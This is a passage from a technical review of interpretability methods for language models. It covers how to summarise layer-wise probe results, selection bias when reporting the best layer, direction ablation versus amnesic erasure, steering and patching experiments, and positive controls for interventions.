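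One possible reason is that the direction describes the effect of a small addition, while the ablation removes whatever component the activation already has along that direction. If that component is negative, removing it would raise the score for $C$ instead of lowering it. The researchers sensibly used the control only for Pythia-160M, where it never had the wrong sign. They note that they used the same score to judge whether the control was valid and to measure its detection rate, so the combined detection rate of 0.90 depends on having kept the settings where the control worked.

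Even a working control validates only the intervention it tests. Of the 222 features that had failed the ablation test, 100 passed when the researchers activated them where they were normally silent. A study that plants signals in different layers faces the same risks. Before judging the probe by a failed detection, the researcher should check that the activations at that layer moved in the intended direction and by the intended amount.

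## Where a property is readable, computed and used

In Leung's experiment on Gemma, negated sentiment became clearly readable at about layer 5. A control like this gives researchers a reason to trust the layer at which the same set-up first reads another property. It does not show that the model computes either property at the layer where a probe first reads it, or that the model's output depends on that layer. Even a claim about where a property becomes readable depends on how the researcher reduces the curve of probe results across layers to a single layer.

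### Turning a curve into a layer

Suppose a researcher trains two kinds of probe on an eight-layer model. One reads a single layer, and the other, a cumulative probe, reads that layer and every layer below it.

| Layer | Accuracy, this layer only | Accuracy, all layers so far | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | |
| 1 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 2.0 |
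| 4 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 |

The best layer is 7. Layer 2 is the first to score above 75 per cent, but layer 5 is the first above 80 per cent. *Refit the Probe* uses the shallowest layer within half a point of the maximum, which is layer 6 here. In that study's small networks, several neighbouring layers scored exactly 100 per cent on one task, so the "best" layer changed with the random seed.

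Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, instead use a "belief point", the layer where the average probe score for positive examples rises most in a single step. The same rule applied to accuracy gives layer 5 in the table. A raw probe score can also rise because the activations get larger, so a belief point needs the same check for activation size as Reblitz-Richardson's noise test.

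Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, average over the gains of the cumulative probes. If $\Delta_l$ is the gain from adding layer $l$, the expected layer is

$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta_l}.$$

For the invented curve this is 91.3/30, or about 3.0. Layer 3 itself adds only 2 points, and the average falls there because it lies between the gains at layers 1 and 2 and the large gain at layer 5.

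The formula ignores whatever the probe already gets right at layer 0. If a control scores 100 per cent at every layer, every gain is zero and the expected layer is 0/0, which is undefined. If the score instead rose from 99.9 to 100 per cent at layer 9 and didn't change at any other layer, the expected layer would be 9 because of a gain of only 0.1 percentage points.

### The order of linguistic tasks in BERT

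Older language-processing systems worked in a fixed order, labelling parts of speech first, then parsing the sentence, and later resolving coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). Tenney and colleagues used eight labelling tasks to test whether the layers of the 24-layer BERT model follow a similar order. Parts of speech came earliest, followed by constituents, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference.

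Tenney and colleagues also gave a probe access to all the layers at once and recorded the weight it learned to put on each. Both measures put the tasks in broadly the same order, but at different depths. For many tasks, the gains from adding a layer were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They explain that shallow cues settle many examples in the early layers, while harder examples may need many more layers.

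This mixture of easy and hard examples complicates comparisons between tasks. Suppose BERT resolves easy examples at layer 2 and hard ones at layer 10 in every task. If 80 per cent of the resolved examples are easy in one task and 20 per cent in another, the expected layers are 3.6 and 8.4. These differ by almost five layers even though BERT resolves each kind of example at the same layer in both tasks.

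Individual sentences did not always follow the average order either. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying Toronto as the thing being "smoked".

Later studies questioned how much the order explains. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a roughly similar order in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, but the order was less tidy when it examined part-of-speech tagging more closely. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) introduced GridLoc, a probe that also accounts for token position, training round and random seed. They found stronger regularities than layer depth with it, and suggest that depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works.

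Also in 2022, Kunz and Kuhlmann measured how much each layer improved on the one before it, instead of looking for the layer with the highest score. They found that the first layers added the most. They also compared two pairs of syntactic tasks, each with a simpler and a more complex task, and the expected order held for only one pair. The dispute is therefore partly about how to summarize the scores across layers, because a task's score can peak in the middle of the network even when most of the improvement comes in the first few layers.

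### Reporting the best of many layers

Taking the maximum over layers also inflates the score. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) probed language models for who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave" (John) and "John told Mary to leave" (Mary). They used 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German. For each model, they report the best probe's score across all layers and five combinations of token positions, and acknowledge that this "carries selection optimism".

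A rough calculation shows how much selecting the best probe could raise the score. On 48 balanced items, the accuracy of a probe at chance has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The best of 20 independent probes at chance would average about 63 per cent, and the best of 200 about 70. The largest model has 40 layers, which gives 200 combinations, but neighbouring layers produce similar scores, so there are effectively fewer than 200 independent probes. Selection alone might therefore explain the best scores on the two Gemma models (0.604 and 0.667), but not the perfect score on Qwen3-14B.

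Lu and colleagues' main finding is that probes do at least as well as the model's own output matrix applied to intermediate layers, which does at least as well as the model's answers. This ordering follows partly from the scoring, which uses the probe's best result across many layers and token combinations, the output matrix's best result across many layers, and the answers' average over two prompt formats. The largest gap, 0.903 for the probe against 0.250 for the answers, is too wide for the scoring to explain.

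As a check, they held out all sentences with a given main verb and retrained the probe. For sentences like the "promised" example, the perfect score on Qwen3-14B fell to 0.889, while the peaks of the six smaller models depended heavily on the verb. This is a good test for memorised verbs, but it does not remove the selection effect, because it rescores the same 48 sentences at a layer chosen partly using those sentences. Choosing the layer on one set of sentences and scoring it on another would remove it. Where data are scarce, researchers can also take the best layer in every shuffled-label run, so that the control benefits from the same selection.

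In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) used one corpus to choose each model's best layer for reading grammatical structure, then applied the probe to sentences from a separate benchmark of grammatical judgements. Across 32 models, the accuracy of their main probe explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in how well the models judged grammar, and the relationship was not statistically significant. With so few models, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but probe accuracy was clearly a poor guide to behaviour.

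### Removing what the probe reads

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers often remove the direction that a probe reads and measure the damage. If $w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the operation replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w.$$

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang applied the method at every layer of three pretrained models that had been fine-tuned to track nesting depth in strings of brackets. Mamba is a recurrent alternative to the transformer. Damage is the share of its above-chance accuracy that a model lost, averaged over four training runs.

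| Model | Layer with best probe | Damage there | Layer with most damage | Damage there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 19% | 7 | 30% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 4% | 9 | 21% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 1% | 19 | 46% |

Jiang's layer 0 is the output of the first block, not the embeddings. In Pythia-410M, the two peaks are 13 layers apart. A researcher who assumed that the model relies most on depth where a probe reads it best would look for that reliance in the wrong half of the network.

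The exact distance between the probe's best layer and the layer with the most damage is uncertain. The 21 per cent at layer 9 has a standard deviation of 23 points across runs, and the probe's curve is nearly flat at the top. In Pythia-160M, the shallowest layer within half a point of the probe's maximum falls between layers 6 and 10, depending on the run. That range includes the layer with the most damage, so some of the gap in that model comes from how the best layer is chosen. In Mamba-130M, the same criterion gives layers 20 to 23, which are still later than layer 19, where damage peaks.

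Jiang's main objection is that removing one direction does not remove the property. Suppose a layer stores a binary value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and the effect on the model does not show whether it depends on $y$. The model fails if later blocks read the first coordinate, even though the value is still there, and it is unharmed if they read the second, even though it depends on the value.

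If the operation had removed the property, a new probe trained on the altered activations would score at chance. In a small transformer trained on the bracket task, probe accuracy was instead 1.000 both before and after the operation. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 combinations of task, architecture and random seed.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) had already used a more thorough test of whether a model uses a property. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, fits a linear probe, removes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats on what remains until linear probes can no longer read the property. The rest of the model then runs on the altered activations. If its word predictions worsen more than they do after a control removal, the model was using something the procedure removed.

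When applied to BERT, the test gave different results from the layer curve. Probes could read broad part-of-speech categories from every layer with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Removing this information did the most damage at layer 11 when the words were visible in the input, and around layer 3 and at layer 12 when they were masked. For named entities, however, the results followed a similar trend to Tenney and colleagues' order, with a loss of 31 points at layer 11.

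Damage is hard to compare between layers because a later removal leaves fewer blocks that might rebuild the property from other information. In a 12-layer model, nine blocks remain after a removal at layer 3 and one after a removal at layer 11. Greater damage at a late layer may therefore be partly due to the model having less opportunity to recover.

Jiang combined this kind of erasure with refitted probes, and also erased random subspaces of the same size for comparison, since removing enough directions will harm any model. In small networks trained on parity and on a task that tracks a sequence of permutations, erasing a single direction eliminated at most 5 per cent of accuracy above chance. Erasing the whole subspace eliminated 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while erasing random subspaces eliminated at most 4 per cent. The single-direction test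 would have wrongly suggested that the networks did not rely on the property.

However, the erased layer was usually the network's last, and the erased property was the answer the network had to give, so a successful erasure was almost certain to reduce accuracy. These results show that the method can detect dependence, but they are weaker evidence of which layers depend on which properties. In one exception, a Mamba network kept solving parity even though a new probe scored only 0.514 after the erasure, presumably because the answer remained in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

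Jiang did not run the full erasure at every layer. The peak at layer 9 of Pythia-410M therefore shows where the model is most sensitive to losing one direction, which may not be where it depends most on nesting depth. Jiang also points out that even a full erasure does not show where the model computes the depth.

### Finding a decision and changing it

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied cases where a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in otherwise correct working. They applied the model's output matrix to each layer's activations to measure how strongly the layer favoured the sign the model wrote. They then subtracted a "minus" direction at the late layers that contributed most to the choice, and counted how many written minus signs changed to plus. The table gives their results for errors in calculating determinants.

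| Model | Errors whose sign peaks in the last quarter of the layers | Minus signs changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% |

On a second task, integration by parts, the same subtraction changed 37 to 81 per cent of the signs in the first four models and 4 per cent in Phi. A random direction of the same size changed 1 sign in 923 across the whole experiment, so the effect in the first four models is specific to the chosen direction. The Phi result shows that finding where a model makes a decision is not always enough to change that decision.

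The comparison is weaker evidence about whether location can ever predict steering. The study counts only cases where the written sign has a clear lead at the final layer, which makes a late peak likely. The peak was also late in four of the five models on simple subtraction problems that they nearly always answered correctly. A measure that is high for every model can't explain much about why steering works in some and not in others. A finer breakdown by layer was more informative, since about 15 of Phi's late layers contributed to the sign, compared with a handful in the other models.

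Phi's low rate doesn't mean the direction has no effect either. Phi's preferred sign typically led by 17.8 logits (units of the model's raw output score), so an intervention could shrink the lead considerably without changing the written sign. A stronger intervention had this result, and adjusting the strength for each case changed about half the signs.

The direction also had a narrower meaning than "error", since Llama used it to write minus signs whether or not they were correct. Subtracting it spoiled 131 of 138 correct minus signs on determinants and none of 72 correct plus signs.

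Lu and colleagues used patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Adding the probe's direction to the activations did not correct the answers at any strength, but patching sometimes did. In two base models, patching worked best within about two layers of the probe's peak. In two instruction-tuned models, it worked best ten layers after the probe's peak, at layers 26 and 27. They started each sweep at the probe's peak, so they could not have found an earlier effect. Jiang's damage peaks came before the probe peaks, so researchers cannot use a fixed offset to infer one from the other.

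### Two views of layer curves

Some researchers treat layer curves as useful descriptions in their own right. A curve is cheap to produce and is enough for someone who only wants a detector. Curves can also reflect what a network has learned to do. *Refit the Probe* trained small transformers on the same bracket strings, some to predict the type of the innermost open bracket and others to predict nesting depth. At the third of four layers, a probe for bracket type scored 0.961 on the first group and 0.543 on the second, on test items where counts and recent tokens gave exactly 0.500. (The difference did not hold up in larger pretrained models at matched task accuracy.)

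On the stricter view, only an intervention can support a claim about location. Palit and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-2B, removing features that contributed to a toxicity probe cut the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 but did not change the next token in any prompt. Removing features that mattered only for the next token changed that token every time and left the probe's score almost unchanged. The probe's score alone would not have revealed these effects on the next token. However, the next token may not have depended on toxicity in those prompts, so the model could still use the concept elsewhere.

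Probes and interventions support different claims. The stricter view is right about use but too demanding about readability, which is a claim about what a probe can do. It also overstates what interventions show about computation.

| Evidence at layer $k$ | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe beats the floor on held-out items | Readable at $k$ |
| The same, and probes at all earlier layers find nothing while a control of similar difficulty passes there | First readable at $k$, for this probe and these tokens |
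| Erasing the property harms the model, a refitted probe scores at chance, and random subspaces do little harm | Used by the layers after $k$ |
| Patching in an activation changes the output to match the other run | Something in that activation is used, though it may not be the target property |
| The ingredients are readable before block $k$, the property is readable only after it, and disabling the block prevents this | Computed at $k$ |

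For negated sentiment, the test in the last row would start from activations where a probe can read the adjective's sentiment and the presence of "not", but not their combination. Disabling the next block should leave both readable but stop the combination from appearing. The probe needs access to every token, to rule out the possibility that the block only copies the combination from another position. A layer-dependent positive control helps with the first two rows of the table. It also helps with the last row by making the earlier null result credible, but it cannot provide the evidence about use.

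### A positive control for the intervention

An intervention with no effect is as ambiguous as a probe that finds nothing. The model may not use the property, or the intervention may have failed, as the control at layer 8 of Pythia-410M did in the sparse-autoencoder study. Comparing the intervention with random directions can't distinguish these cases, because it only shows whether an observed effect is specific to the chosen direction. Refitting the probe shows whether the property is gone, but not whether the outcome measure would change as a result.

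Some checks on interventions are as uninformative about location as a perfect probe score. When Jiang patched the position where Mamba-130M gives its answer, after the final block, the output recovered completely. Nothing after that point could interfere, so full recovery was guaranteed and the result only checks the code. Patching one block earlier does provide evidence about the model, and it recovered 97.5 per cent of the difference in output scores on parity and 98.4 per cent on brackets.

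For a transformer that reads from left to right, patching also allows a control whose result must vary by layer. The control uses two prompts that differ in a single word before the last token, and copies that word's vector from one run into the other. At layer 0, this is the same as changing the word, so the output must exactly match that of the prompt the vector came from. After the last block, the patch must have no effect, because no attention block remains to carry the information to the last token. Patching the last token instead must have no effect at layer 0 and a complete effect after the last block.

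A researcher can write down these four endpoints before running anything. A flat or reversed curve would reveal duplicated or misordered layers. The endpoints confirm that the intervention acts on the intended layer, but they do not guarantee sensitivity in the middle layers, where a planted signal of known strength would be a better test. The layers between the endpoints show when the word's information starts to matter at other positions.
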